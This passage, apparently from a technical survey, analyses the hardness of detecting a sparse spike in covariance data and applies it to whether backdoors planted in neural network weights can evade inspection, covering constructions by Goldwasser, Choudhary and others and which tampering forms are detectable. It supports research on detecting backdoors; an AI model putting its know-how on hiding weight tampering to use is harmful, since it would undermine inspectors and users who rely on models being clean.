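D ≤ k²/(nθ²).

Between 1/√3 and 1, they need D to be at most k²/d times a factor that shrinks as the eigenvalue transition approaches. They also proved that Adv(D) grows without limit above the transition, and that it does so below the transition too if the spike is sparse enough.

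Up to constants and logarithms, k²/(nθ²) is also the number of coordinates that the partial search described earlier has to guess. A polynomial of degree D has at most exp(D) terms, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so the degree that the theorem rules out corresponds to the running time of the best known search. Choo and d'Orsi found the same trade-off for a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise plus a spike. In that model, polynomials of degree D fail if the signal strength is at most of order k/√D, with a logarithmic correction, and also below the order of the eigenvalue threshold.

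### The calculation for 10,000 neurons

The theorem is asymptotic, but the formula for Adv(D) holds at any size. For d = n = 10,000, k = 100 and θ = 0.5, it gives the following values.

| Highest degree D | Adv(D)² | Largest shift of the mean, in reference standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.156 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.169 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.172 | 0.41 |
| No limit | above e⁸⁰⁰ | above e⁴⁰⁰ |

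The first row is the sum of squared entries. Allowing polynomials of degree 100, most of which no computer could evaluate, improves on it by less than a fifth. The last row is the full second moment. It is too large to show whether exhaustive search works, and the earlier bounds don't settle that at this size either. The sum starts to grow very rapidly somewhere between degrees 100 and 200.

These figures are stronger evidence than the theorem's condition, which at this size would cover only D ≤ 4. But they can't rule out the small advantage that the sum of squared entries already has.

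### Which tests are low-degree polynomials

Diagonal thresholding takes the largest of d sample variances, one for each coordinate. Each variance is a polynomial of degree 2, but their maximum is not a polynomial. A sum of high powers works almost as well as the maximum because the largest term dominates the sum. If V̂_j is the sample variance of coordinate j, the sum of (V̂_j − 1)^(2m) over all coordinates is a polynomial of degree 4m, and an m of order log d is enough to make an outlier stand out.

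The eigenvalue test works in the same way. The trace of Σ̂ᵐ equals the sum of the m-th powers of the eigenvalues, and it has degree 2m because each entry of Σ̂ has degree 2. For recovery, power iteration repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by Σ̂, which turns it towards the top eigenvector. Wein shows that m of order log d is enough when the top eigenvalue exceeds the others by a fixed factor. This is the main reason researchers treat degrees of order log d as "low".

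The constant in front of log d can be large. In the earlier example with θ = 1.5, the top eigenvalue was about 4.17 and the bulk ended at 4. By this crude count, the top eigenvalue outweighs 10,000 others only when (4.17/4)ᵐ > 10,000, which requires m of about 226 and a degree of about 450. The table above therefore doesn't rule out the polynomial version of the eigenvalue test. That test fails at θ = 0.5 for the reasons given earlier.

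Choo and d'Orsi report that low-degree polynomials also match covariance thresholding. Wein adds counts of small subgraphs to the list of methods that low-degree polynomials match, and expects most message-passing algorithms to belong on it, though researchers have checked this only in some settings. The list does not include Markov chains or convex programs, including semidefinite relaxations, and no general theorem shows that these fail whenever low-degree polynomials do.

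A bound is most informative if polynomials of slightly higher degree succeed, since otherwise the whole class might be weak. Ding and colleagues showed only that Adv(D) grows, which doesn't guarantee a working test. Wein reports that nobody has written down a proof that polynomials of degree k²/(nθ²) separate the two distributions in the hard region, or even that polynomials of degree log d do so above the eigenvalue transition. Wein expects both statements to be true and thinks the proof of the second should be similar to a known one for symmetric matrices.

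### The sum-of-squares hierarchy

Some of the missing convex programs belong to the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger semidefinite relaxations. Berthet and Rigollet's test uses the kind of relaxation found at the first level, degree 2. Higher levels add variables for products of several coordinates of the sparse direction, and the constraints those products must satisfy. Solving the degree-D level takes time d^O(D).

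These programs are meant to certify that the data contain no k-sparse direction of high variance. A proof that a program fails starts with pure noise and constructs fake averages for a sparse direction that isn't there. If the fake averages satisfy every constraint, the program cannot rule the direction out. Pseudo-calibration is a way to choose these averages so that low-degree polynomials behave, on average, as they would in data with a planted spike. The hard step is to show that the resulting matrix of averages has no negative eigenvalues.

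For the spiked covariance model, progress was slow. Early results covered only degree 2, and *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2015) extended them to degree 4. *The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures* (2017) treated the symmetric-matrix model at much higher degrees and conjectured that the covariance model behaves the same way. Potechin and Rajendran (2020), in *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems*, largely confirmed this. For small ε > 0, they proved that degree d^(Cε) fails, where C is a constant, if

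θ ≤ √(d^(1−ε)/n) and θ ≤ √(k^(2−ε)/n),

provided that k is at least a fixed power of d and slightly smaller than d, and that θ/k is small enough. *Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) points out that programs of this degree already take subexponential time, far more than any polynomial.

The conditions cover nearly the whole hard region but leave out a strip along its upper edge. If n = d, for instance, the first condition requires θ ≤ d^(−ε/2), which excludes a spike of constant strength. The low-degree theorem does cover such a spike, up to the eigenvalue transition. The proof also uses a slightly different spike from the usual one. Only a fraction of the vectors have extra variance along it, and its length and sparsity are only approximately right.

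Certifying that no sparse direction exists is harder than detecting one, because a program that certifies absence also gives a test, while a test need not certify anything. The failure of sum-of-squares at certification is therefore not by itself evidence that detection is hard. But Wein notes that proofs by pseudo-calibration contain a low-degree bound for detection more or less as their first step, and the rest of the proof adds a result about a second class of algorithms. Whether low-degree failure always implies sum-of-squares failure for problems of this kind is an open conjecture. Researchers have converted sum-of-squares algorithms into eigenvalue methods on matrices with low-degree entries, but a huge negative eigenvalue could cause power iteration to miss the informative one.

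### Statistical queries

In the statistical query model, an algorithm has access only to approximate averages over the unknown distribution. For each query, it chooses a function of a single vector, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average. An adversary may distort this average by about as much as sampling error would for n vectors. The function can be arbitrarily hard to compute, but it can't compare one sampled vector with another.

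One possible query is for the fraction of vectors whose squared length exceeds d. This fraction is about a half on reference data, and a spike raises it by about 0.28·θ/√d. The adversary can change each answer by up to 0.5/√n, so this single query detects the spike when θ is above about 3.5√(d/n).

Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*, derived lower bounds for sparse PCA from a quantity called the statistical dimension. For the spike, it is the largest q such that the average of

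(1 − θ²(v·v′)²)^(−1/2) − 1

is at most 1/n over every set of pairs v, v′ with probability at least 1/q². Any algorithm in the model then needs about q queries at the accuracy of n/3 vectors.

Over all pairs, the average is about θ²/(2d), which reaches 1/n at θ = √(2d/n). Over pairs that share exactly one coordinate, it is θ²/(2k²), which reaches 1/n at θ = √2·k/√n. These barriers match the two familiar thresholds up to constants. For wide spikes, θ must be lower by a further factor of order √(log d) to rule out every polynomial number of queries, because larger values of q include rarer pairs with larger overlaps. The model therefore doesn't give the exact location of the eigenvalue transition, and Wein knows of no statistical query result that does.

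The main theorem of Brennan and colleagues relates lower bounds for statistical query algorithms to lower bounds for low-degree polynomials. If an algorithm succeeds with far fewer than 2^(m/2) queries, each as accurate as an estimate from n/3 vectors, then some polynomial of degree at most m² distinguishes the two distributions using 4nm vectors. Conversely, if a polynomial of degree m succeeds, the statistical dimension is at most 2^O(m), so it can't be used to prove a large lower bound on the number of queries.

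The theorem applies only if no function of very high degree in just a few vectors is informative. Planted clique violates this condition if the whole graph counts as one sample, because the single query "does this graph contain a clique of size K?" solves the problem. The condition allows problems like sparse PCA, where the evidence is spread over many vectors. The theorem relates two methods of proving lower bounds, but it doesn't imply that the two classes of algorithm are equally powerful.

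### Gaps in the search landscape

Local search starts from some set of k coordinates and repeatedly swaps a few of them, usually keeping changes that raise the sample variance. The overlap gap property obstructs this search. It holds when every set with high sample variance either has little in common with the true spike or is close to it. A search that starts far from the spike then has to pass through sets with lower variance to reach it.

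For a model closely related to the sparse spike, Ben Arous, Wein and Zadik proved that this property holds in a substantial part of the hard region. They also showed that a natural family of Markov chains, which make random local changes and favour better scores, needs about as much time as the partial search. Like most results of this kind, theirs assumes the worst possible starting point, so a chain that starts from a random or well-chosen point might be faster.

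The overlap gap property concerns finding the spike, so it does not directly show that detection is hard. It can also make finding the spike look harder than it is. Wein reports that in planted clique, the property appears to persist up to cliques of about N^(2/3) vertices, even though simple algorithms find cliques of about √N vertices. Letting the search use sets much larger than the clique moves the barrier to √N.

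In problems with a planted signal, the overlap gap property also doesn't imply that low-degree polynomials fail. The closest link between the two is the overlap between two random spikes. For Gaussian noise added to a signal, researchers have proved that limiting the degree has nearly the same effect on the second moment as discarding pairs with large overlaps, as the calculation for the sparse spike suggested. They have also proved that the simplest local searches can't beat the low-degree threshold in this setting.

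### Recovery

The hardness of recovery is usually measured by the smallest mean squared error that a polynomial of degree D can achieve when estimating one feature of the signal, such as whether coordinate 1 is marked. Always guessing the average, k/d, gives an error of about k/d. A lower bound shows that low-degree polynomials do hardly any better than this guess.

Bounds on estimation error are harder to prove than bounds for detection. The data always come from the planted distribution, whose entries depend on each other, so there is no convenient set of uncorrelated polynomials for computing the optimum. A bound on Adv(D) also doesn't automatically give a bound on the estimation error. Researchers have proved such bounds directly for planted submatrices, dense subgraphs and the symmetric-matrix version of the spike. For the covariance model, they usually argue indirectly, from the hardness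 of detection, because recovery is at least as hard.

That argument doesn't help where detection is easy, and the covariance model has such a region when there are far fewer vectors than coordinates. Potechin and Rajendran describe it as the range where θ is well above √(d/n) but well below both d/n and k/n. In this range, a simple eigenvalue method detects the spike, but no algorithm can recover it, however long it runs. Even if someone knew the marked coordinates and the random pushes gᵢ, averaging the vectors with weights gᵢ would leave noise on the k marked coordinates with about k/(nθ) times the squared length of the signal. With n = 10,000, d = 10⁸, k = 5 × 10⁷ and θ = 200, that ratio is 25. This region doesn't exist in a layer with as many neurons as inputs.

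The planted submatrix problem has a different gap, which is computational. The data are a symmetric d × d matrix of standard normal noise, with a constant λ added to every entry of a hidden k × k block. Suppose d = 10,000, k = 1,000 and λ = 0.05. The block shifts the sum of the entries on and above the diagonal by about 3.5 standard deviations, so detection is easy. But the block's own eigenvalue, λk = 50, is only half the √d = 100 needed for the top eigenvector to reveal the block.

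Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, gave evidence that no fast algorithm can find the block in this situation. The theorem assumes that if low-degree polynomials fail on a related testing problem, other algorithms fail on it too. Under that assumption, when k and λ scale as fixed powers of d, with k above √d, λ tending to zero and λk below √d by a power of d, even weak recovery takes time of about exp(1/λ²) or more, up to small corrections in the exponent. This bound matches the running time of the best known algorithms wherever recovery is possible at all.

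The proof uses the fact that a random guess almost never resembles the hidden signal. An algorithm that reliably finds the signal therefore yields a test with extremely few false alarms, and such a test requires a far larger low-degree advantage than ordinary detection does. This let Li rule out recovery even where Adv(D) is unbounded, as long as it doesn't grow too fast. Li used the same method to reproduce earlier bounds for dense subgraphs and for communities in random graphs, and to prove new ones for three other models, but didn't apply it to the spiked covariance model. A spike with only positive entries would be a natural case to study, since the fixed-direction test from an earlier section can detect it at strengths where no known fast algorithm locates its coordinates.

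### How much the agreement is worth

Detecting the sparse spike becomes hard for low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares programs and statistical queries near the same two thresholds, k/√n and √(d/n). This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the methods are related. The low-degree advantage and the statistical dimension both summarize how much two random spikes overlap. The high-degree sum-of-squares bounds build their fake averages from low-degree polynomials, and the low-degree method grew out of the sum-of-squares proof for planted clique.

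The reductions are not fully separate from these lower bounds either. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* points out that Berthet and Rigollet's reduction turns sum-of-squares lower bounds for planted clique into lower bounds for sparse PCA. The planted clique conjecture is also believed partly because these same classes of algorithm fail to solve planted clique.

If the shared approach leaves out some feature of the problem that a fast algorithm could use, all of these methods probably leave it out. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of algorithm, but much better evidence about familiar ones, because the classes differ. Statistical queries allow unlimited computation on each vector, and sum-of-squares covers a large family of convex programs that nobody knows how to write as low-degree polynomials. An inspector has good reason to expect that a better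 eigenvalue method or a larger semidefinite program will not beat the known thresholds by a large factor.

The methods can also disagree. Wein notes that statistical queries, message passing and the overlap gap property all give thresholds for tensor PCA that known fast algorithms beat, while low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares give the right threshold. No similar disagreement has appeared for the sparse spike. The partial search is probably the most independent check, since its running time comes from analysing an actual algorithm and still matches the low-degree bound.

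## Whether low-degree bounds predict hardness for every fast algorithm

Researchers usually treat a low-degree bound as a prediction that every fast algorithm will fail. Hopkins made this idea precise as the low-degree conjecture in a 2018 doctoral thesis. Counterexamples from 2025 and 2026 disproved the conjecture, so researchers can no longer rely on it to conclude from a low-degree bound for the sparse spike that every fast test fails.

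### The conjecture and its conditions

The simplest case of the conjecture concerns a graph on N vertices. It assumes four things:

1. In the reference graph, a separate fair coin toss decides each possible edge.
2. Relabelling the vertices doesn't change the planted distribution.
3. The planted graph is noisy. For each pair of vertices, a new coin toss replaces the original outcome with some fixed probability ε.
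4. Before the noise, the low-degree advantage Adv(D) stays bounded up to a degree D of at least (log N)^(1+c), for some constant c > 0.

Under these assumptions, the conjecture rules out strong detection in polynomial time. Hopkins also proposed a stronger version for larger D, in which a bounded Adv(D) rules out strong detection in time below about N^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

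The degree has to go beyond log N because polynomials of degree about log N can already approximate many eigenvalue tests. Holmgren and Wein's *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (2020) shows why noise is needed, using a long list of random equations that each give the sum of a few unknown bits modulo 2. In planted data the equations have a solution, and in reference data the right-hand sides are coin flips. Low-degree polynomials can't tell the two cases apart, but Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, quickly determines whether a solution exists.

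Gaussian elimination adds equations together, which also adds their errors. If 1% of the right-hand sides are wrong and a step combines 1,000 equations, the probability that the result is correct exceeds one half by less than one in a billion.

The lattice algorithm LLL, which finds the hidden direction of noiseless Gaussian pancakes, is just as fragile. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* shows that LLL can succeed with far fewer vectors than low-degree bounds predict. When each vector's component along the secret direction is exactly 1 or −1, the bounds suggest that a fast algorithm needs about d² vectors, which is 100 million for d = 10,000, but LLL needs only 10,001.

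It is less clear how much noise the conjecture should require. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) gives an algorithm for noisy equations that does better than the usual low-degree predictions when the share of wrong equations is N^(−0.7). It doesn't count as a counterexample, because that share goes to zero as N grows.

The sparse spiked model meets the noise condition automatically. The natural way to add noise to Gaussian data is to replace each vector x with √(1−ε)·x + √ε·y, where y is fresh noise from N(0, I). If x has covariance I + θvvᵀ, the result has covariance I + (1−ε)θvvᵀ, which is the same model with a slightly weaker spike. A test that detects the weaker spike therefore tolerates this noise.

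The symmetry condition excludes error-correcting codes. A code is a set of allowed strings, called codewords, that differ from each other in so many places that a decoder can repair a corrupted one. Holmgren and Wein use codes in which any small set of positions in a random codeword behaves exactly like coin flips, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage over guessing. A fast test runs the decoder to check whether a codeword is nearby, but the decoder needs to know the order of the positions, which symmetry is supposed to hide.

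Holmgren and Wein found a way around the symmetry condition for real-valued data. Hopkins's noise replaced a few of the numbers and left the others unchanged, so each number's digits could encode its position. Adding a little noise to every number, as in the formula above, prevents this.

*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives another example without symmetry. It constructs systems of equations for which low-degree bounds suggest exponential hardness, yet a decoder detects a planted solution in time polynomial in the number of equations, even if a third of the right-hand sides are wrong.

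Holmgren and Wein point out that the spiked covariance model satisfies only a looser form of the symmetry condition. Its data form an n × d matrix, and one can reorder the vectors and the coordinates separately but can't swap a vector with a coordinate.

### A polynomial hidden in a graph

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted the stronger version of the conjecture with all its conditions in place. They build the planted graph as follows:

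1. Choose a random polynomial p with m coefficients over a finite field, which is a number system with finitely many elements (here about N).
2. Pick about N/2 random points α and compute p(α) for each.
3. Write each pair (α, p(α)) as a column of about 2 log₂ N bits, and place these columns in the adjacency matrix.
4. Fill the rest of the matrix with coin flips and shuffle the vertices.

Any m − 1 values of a random polynomial with m coefficients are independent. Any m − 1 entries of the matrix therefore behave exactly like independent coin flips, and Adv(D) stays at its minimum of 1 for every D below m. In this construction, m can be as large as N^(1−6ε).

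To detect the polynomial, the test guesses which vertices hold the bits and in what order, reads off the pairs, and runs a list decoder. The decoder finds every low-degree polynomial that passes through enough of the given points, even if most of the points are wrong. On reference data, no such polynomial exists. Noise leaves many pairs intact because each pair depends on few edges. For N = 10,000, a pair takes 28 bits, so about 75% of the pairs survive when ε is 1%.

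There are about 10¹¹² ordered choices of 28 vertices out of 10,000, so nobody could run this test at that size. But its running time is quasi-polynomial, N^O(log N), while the stronger conjecture predicted nearly exponential time.

Most of that time goes into finding the hidden vertices. Buhai and colleagues also considered arrays with three sides of different lengths, where symmetry means reordering within each side. If two of the sides have length √(log N), there are few enough orders to try that the same idea gives a polynomial-time test. Such arrays fall outside Hopkins's original setting, but so does the n × d matrix of the spiked model.

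### A test that computes a rank

Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, found a construction that needs no search and so refuted the polynomial-time version too.

In Mao's planted graph, every vertex has a hidden bit string of length proportional to log N. A random rule uses two vertices' strings to determine whether an edge joins them. With one string fixed, the rule is a polynomial modulo 2 of degree at most r in the bits of the other, where r is a constant such as 3. Mao chooses the strings so that any set of up to about (log N)^(r−1) edges behaves exactly like independent coin flips, which makes Adv(D) equal to 1 up to that degree. Finally, Mao shuffles the vertices to provide the symmetry.

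The test works like this:

1. Pick some "anchor" vertices, their number proportional to log N, and about √N other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, list the bits that show which anchors it has edges to.
3. Extend each list with the products of up to s of its bits. With s = 2, for example, the list (a, b, c) becomes (1, a, b, c, ab, ac, bc).
4. Make each extended list a column of a matrix, and use Gaussian elimination to find the matrix's rank modulo 2.
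5. Answer "planted" if the rank is less than the number of columns, which means that some set of columns adds up to zero.

The lists are random on reference data, and the extended lists have many more entries than there are columns. A theorem about Reed–Muller codes, which consist of the values of low-degree polynomials modulo 2, shows that the columns are then almost certainly independent.

On planted data, each bit in a list is a polynomial of degree at most r in the vertex's hidden string, so a product of s bits has degree at most rs. The hidden strings are short and s is a small multiple of log N, so there are fewer independent polynomials of that degree than there are columns. The rank can't exceed the number of independent polynomials, so some columns must add up to zero.

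The test survives noise because each column depends on only a few edges. With 40 anchors and ε = 1%, about two thirds of the columns are clean, meaning they contain no resampled edge. Clean columns that add up to zero do so regardless of what the other columns contain, and the test works without identifying which columns are clean. As N grows, the share of clean columns shrinks, but if ε is below a certain constant, they still outnumber the independent polynomials.

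The whole test takes order N² steps, which is linear in the size of the input because a graph on N vertices has about N²/2 possible edges. Mao also extends the example to Gaussian data by using the edges to set the signs of the entries in a matrix of normal random numbers, so the conjecture fails even when the reference distribution is Gaussian.

The example has two limitations. First, it is asymptotic, and in the most explicit version of the construction, the number of independent polynomials drops below √N only when the graph has more than about 10¹⁵ vertices, even with r = 3 and s = 1. Second, it shows only that polynomials of degree up to a fixed power of log N fail, whereas in the slower example of Buhai and colleagues they fail up to degree nearly N. Neither example refutes the weaker claim that, for symmetric graphs, a bounded advantage at degrees up to some fixed power of N rules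 out polynomial-time tests. That claim matters for the spike because the spike's low-degree bound extends to degrees up to a power of d inside the hard region.

### Reference distributions with dependent entries

Two further counterexamples do not use codes, but their reference distributions have dependent entries. The first comes from *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026). In it, a small share of the data vectors lies on a hidden low-dimensional subspace, such as a line. The reference distribution has no preferred direction, but its vectors vary widely in length, as they would if each standard normal vector were multiplied by its own random number.

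In the simplest case, the hidden subspace is the origin. Suppose d = 10,000 and 1% of the planted vectors are zero. Among about 920 vectors, roughly nine are then zero, and a test that checks each vector's length will find them. Yet Jia and Vijayaraghavan prove that in this kind of setting the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of order √d/log d. If the hidden subspace is a line, the test looks for two nearly parallel vectors instead. Both tests still work if someone moves every vector slightly or redraws a fraction of the planted vectors from the reference distribution.

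These tests rely on anti-concentration, which means that the reference distribution puts very little probability in any small region. Low-degree polynomials are bad at measuring this because they can't form a narrow bump around one point. Their failure here depends on the vectors varying in length. If the reference distribution were N(0, I), the squared length of a vector would average 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 141, so a zero vector would be 71 standard deviations below the mean. The sum of (|x|² − d)² over all the vectors, a polynomial of degree 4, would easily detect it.

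The second example, by Buhai and colleagues, contradicts the common belief that low-degree polynomials capture all simple eigenvalue methods. Their reference matrices have no positive eigenvalues, while a planted matrix has one tiny positive eigenvalue, about 1 divided by a power of N. Computing the largest eigenvalue detects the planted matrix even with added noise, but polynomials of degree up to about N^(1/3) fail. Sums of powers of the eigenvalues can't resolve such a small gap. A spike of fixed strength above √(d/n) leaves a much larger gap, which doesn't shrink as d and n grow together.

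### What low-degree failure does imply

In some settings, the failure of low-degree tests has provable consequences. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) proves three such results, all for planted data with added noise.

The strongest result concerns strings of N bits whose planted distribution does not change when the positions are reordered. If Adv(D)² − 1 is at most δ for some D of order log N, then no test, fast or slow, has an advantage greater than order δ + 1/√N on the noisy data. Because of the symmetry, only the number of ones can carry information. Low-degree polynomials capture the coarse features of that number's distribution, and the noise removes the fine ones.

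For vectors of N real numbers with a Gaussian reference distribution, the conclusion is weaker. If the low-degree advantage is small enough, it rules out every test that uses only symmetric polynomials (those that ignore the order of the coordinates) of degree up to about log N/log log N. The test may process the values of these polynomials in any way.

The third result is for symmetric matrices of Gaussian noise and covers signed subgraph counts, such as the sum of M_ab·M_bc·M_ca over all triangles. For any fixed connected subgraph, the count has nearly the same distribution on reference data and on noisy planted data, so no test based on that count alone can succeed. An ordinary low-degree bound compares only means and standard deviations, so it doesn't rule out a test that uses some other difference between the two distributions. This result rules out such tests for these polynomials.

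Hsieh and colleagues apply the third result to the symmetric-matrix version of the sparse spike, with k = d^0.4 and a signal strength of d^0.3. Exhaustive search needs only about d^0.2, while known fast algorithms need about d^0.4. The theorem shows that no single count of a fixed subgraph detects this spike. The theorem would have to cover subgraphs whose size grows like log d to exclude eigenvalue tests, or even a test based on the largest entry. None of the three results covers the n × d data matrix of the spiked covariance model.

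*Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that low-degree failure can also rule out every test, fast or slow, for a hidden copy of a given graph in a sparse random graph after noise is added. This holds if vertices in the reference graph have at most one neighbour on average and the failure extends slightly beyond degree log N. With more neighbours, the theorem also requires the hidden graph to have a small treewidth, meaning that it must be fairly similar to a tree. Some such restriction is necessary, because Chen and Li also construct hidden graphs that low-degree polynomials can't detect but an unlimited search can, even after noise.

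As with those hidden graphs, exhaustive search detects the sparse spike throughout the hard region, and noise lowers θ only slightly. The failure of low-degree tests there therefore can't imply that all tests fail. Any useful theorem would have to separate fast tests from slow ones, and none of these results does.

### What remains of the case for the sparse spike

None of the counterexamples gives a faster way to detect a sparse spike. Of the two that satisfy Hopkins's conditions, one hides points on a polynomial and the other hides edges that are exact polynomials of short strings. The tests that detect them use this algebraic structure, and nobody has found comparable structure in a sparse spike.

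The counterexamples show that noise, symmetry and a simple reference distribution are not enough for a low-degree bound to rule out every fast algorithm. Nobody has settled what further condition is needed. Mao suggests excluding algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after resampling. Taken literally, this is close to circular, since the conjecture is supposed to predict whether a fast algorithm can detect anything. Researchers still use the conjecture as a rule of thumb. For example, *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) uses it to argue that an algorithm is nearly optimal, without stating its precise conditions.

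Buhai and colleagues recommend much more caution for new problems than for old ones. For planted clique, they consider decades of failed attempts perhaps as strong as any other evidence of hardness. The standard sparse spike also has a long record of failed attempts. A tamperer who modifies the spike to evade a particular test creates a new problem with no such record, so a low-degree bound might be the only evidence of hardness. These records may also become weaker evidence as AI systems join the search for fast algorithms. Mao arrived at the final construction through several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6, and used GPT 6 to reduce the running time to linear.

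The refutations weaken the claim that detecting the spike takes time of about exp(k²/(nθ²)), which depends on low-degree bounds and on no one having found a better search. Buhai and colleagues refuted the general principle behind this claim by giving a quasi-polynomial test for a problem where low-degree bounds predicted nearly exponential time. Any estimate of a hidden spike's security in bits relies on the same claim. The refutations don't affect the reductions from planted clique, which cover the whole hard region when n and d are of the same order but can't establish more than quasi-polynomial hardness.

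## From a hardness theorem to undetectable tampering, premise by premise

Even if fast algorithms really do fail in the hard region, it doesn't follow immediately that tampering with a network's weights is undetectable. The argument needs five premises:

1. The weights of a clean network follow the reference distribution.
2. Tampering changes that distribution only by adding a sparse spike in a random direction.
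3. The values of d, n, k and θ lie in the hard region.
4. The hardness assumption holds, in a form strong enough for the conclusion.
5. The inspector has to decide from the weights alone.

The premise about the parameters is the easiest to check. If they put the spike above the computational threshold, a known fast test will find it. If another premise fails, the proof of undetectability no longer holds, but the inspector may still have no working test.

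### The theorem for random ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons. Honest training draws the layer's weights from N(0, I). The network averages the neurons' outputs and classifies an input by whether the average exceeds a cutoff, which may depend on the training data.

Their theorem assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the planted clique problem when the clique is much smaller than √N. It covers n proportional to d, k = d^α with α up to 1/2, and θ at most a constant. In that range, according to the theorem, a dishonest supplier can deliver a network with two properties:

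- Someone who holds a secret key can turn a negative classification into a positive one by changing at most k coordinates of the input.
- No polynomial-time algorithm can tell the network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data.

The published paper calls this "a preliminary construction" and leaves the details to a longer version. It gives more attention to a similar theorem that assumes lattice problems are hard and applies to neurons that use a cosine instead of a ReLU.

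The honest and the dishonest supplier differ only in the distribution from which they draw the first layer. Both then run the same fast computation on the same data. Anyone with a fast test for the finished network could therefore test the weight matrix quickly, by carrying out the rest of the training themselves and applying the test to the result. So no fast test on the network can detect tampering better than the best fast test for sparse PCA detects the spike.

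### Clean weights and the reference distribution

The premise about clean weights is true by definition for this network, because honest training draws the first layer from N(0, I) and never changes it. It also holds for any layer whose designers fix it at random normal values. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that such layers are a reasonable design because a random projection onto fewer coordinates roughly preserves the distances between inputs.

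Most networks in use have trained weights, which look different. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, describe the trained weights in their image classifiers as concentrated in a few directions learned from the data, plus a bulk that is nearly the same in every direction. They conclude that an eigenvalue above the edge of the bulk could just as well come from a learned feature as from tampering, and that no general method can tell the two apart.

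This weakens both sides of the argument. Suppose training has given a layer with d = n one useful direction with an extra variance of 3. By the formula for the eigenvalue transition, this direction produces an eigenvalue of about 5.3, while the largest eigenvalue from pure noise is about 4. An inspector who used the cutoff for random weights would reject this layer, and probably every other trained layer. A planted spike of strength 1.5 would produce an eigenvalue of about 4.17 and look like another modest learned feature.

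The spike in this example is hard to identify because the inspector doesn't know what the eigenvalues of a clean layer would have been. The inspector computed this layer's largest eigenvalues correctly in seconds. More computing time wouldn't provide the missing information, but a comparable clean network might. Eggen and colleagues expect that a proof of undetectability for trained networks would need a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has.

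We can avoid this problem without such a description by assuming that a supplier tampers only with the random weights from which training starts, then trains the network honestly with a fast algorithm and public data. If no fast test can tell the tampered starting weights from clean ones, no fast test can tell the trained networks apart either, by the same reasoning as for the cutoff. The clean reference is then the distribution that honest training produces from clean starting weights, however complicated it is.

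The weakness of this version is that training might erase the tampering's effect. The hardness result guarantees only that the two kinds of trained network look alike, which would also be true if the effect had vanished. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far their random-feature constructions survive further training. They prove that any network can be rewritten so that further training doesn't change it, but this rewriting changes the architecture, and the proof of undetectability doesn't cover the rewritten network.

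Other theorems use a clean distribution that makes the proof possible. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, present an attack on pre-trained image classifiers and derive its undetectability from the hardness of sparse PCA. Their clean reference is a copy of the original network with random noise added to some of the weights. Eggen and colleagues object that such a copy is no longer a naturally occurring network.

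Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter. In their experiments, the noisy copy and the original agree on between 97.17% and 99.97% of inputs, and they reason that a sound test has to accept a network that behaves like a clean one. That is a fair answer if the test is meant to assess only behaviour. But an inspector could also reject any network whose weights contain unexplained noise. This policy would reject the noisy copies along with the tampered networks, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

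The table compares four of these theorems.

| Theorem | What counts as clean | Tests that fail | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU neurons | Random normal first layer | Fast tests | Planted clique |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine neurons | Random normal first layer | Fast tests | Lattice problems |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained weights plus random noise | Fast tests | Sparse PCA |
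| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random normal first layer with far fewer neurons than inputs | All tests | None |

Another theorem covers more general networks. It is based on program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in this theorem even the honest networks have to contain obfuscated circuits. An inspector who found such a circuit in an ordinary network would have good reason to be suspicious.

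None of the four references in the table is the network an honest supplier would have trained from start to finish, which is the one a buyer would usually have in mind.

### What tampering leaves behind

The hardness results apply only to a mark that shifts every weight vector along the same sparse direction, by independent, normally distributed amounts with mean zero. A mark of the same size but a different form may be very easy to find.

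For example, take d = n = 10,000, k = 100 and θ = 0.5, which is below the strength of about 0.94 at which the best function of the covariance entries starts to work. Suppose that every vector gets the same push, √θ·v, instead of a random multiple of it. The mean of each marked coordinate then moves by √0.5/√100, or about 0.07. If an inspector averages the 10,000 vectors, the standard error of each coordinate's mean is 0.01, so each marked coordinate is off by about seven standard errors. The largest deviation among 10,000 clean coordinates is about four standard errors. Averaging therefore finds this mark, although the mark adds as much squared length to the vectors, on average, as the spike does.

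The direction also has to be random, so that an inspector has too many candidates to check. But a tamperer who wants a particular effect may prefer some directions, and an inspector who can guess at those preferences has fewer to check. Suppose a million candidates remain. With n = 10,000, the inspector can compute the sample variance along each of them and keep both error rates at 5% for θ as low as about 0.10. When k = 100, this takes about 10¹² multiplications, which is not much for a modern computer. Tests that use no information about the direction need θ to be about nine times as large.

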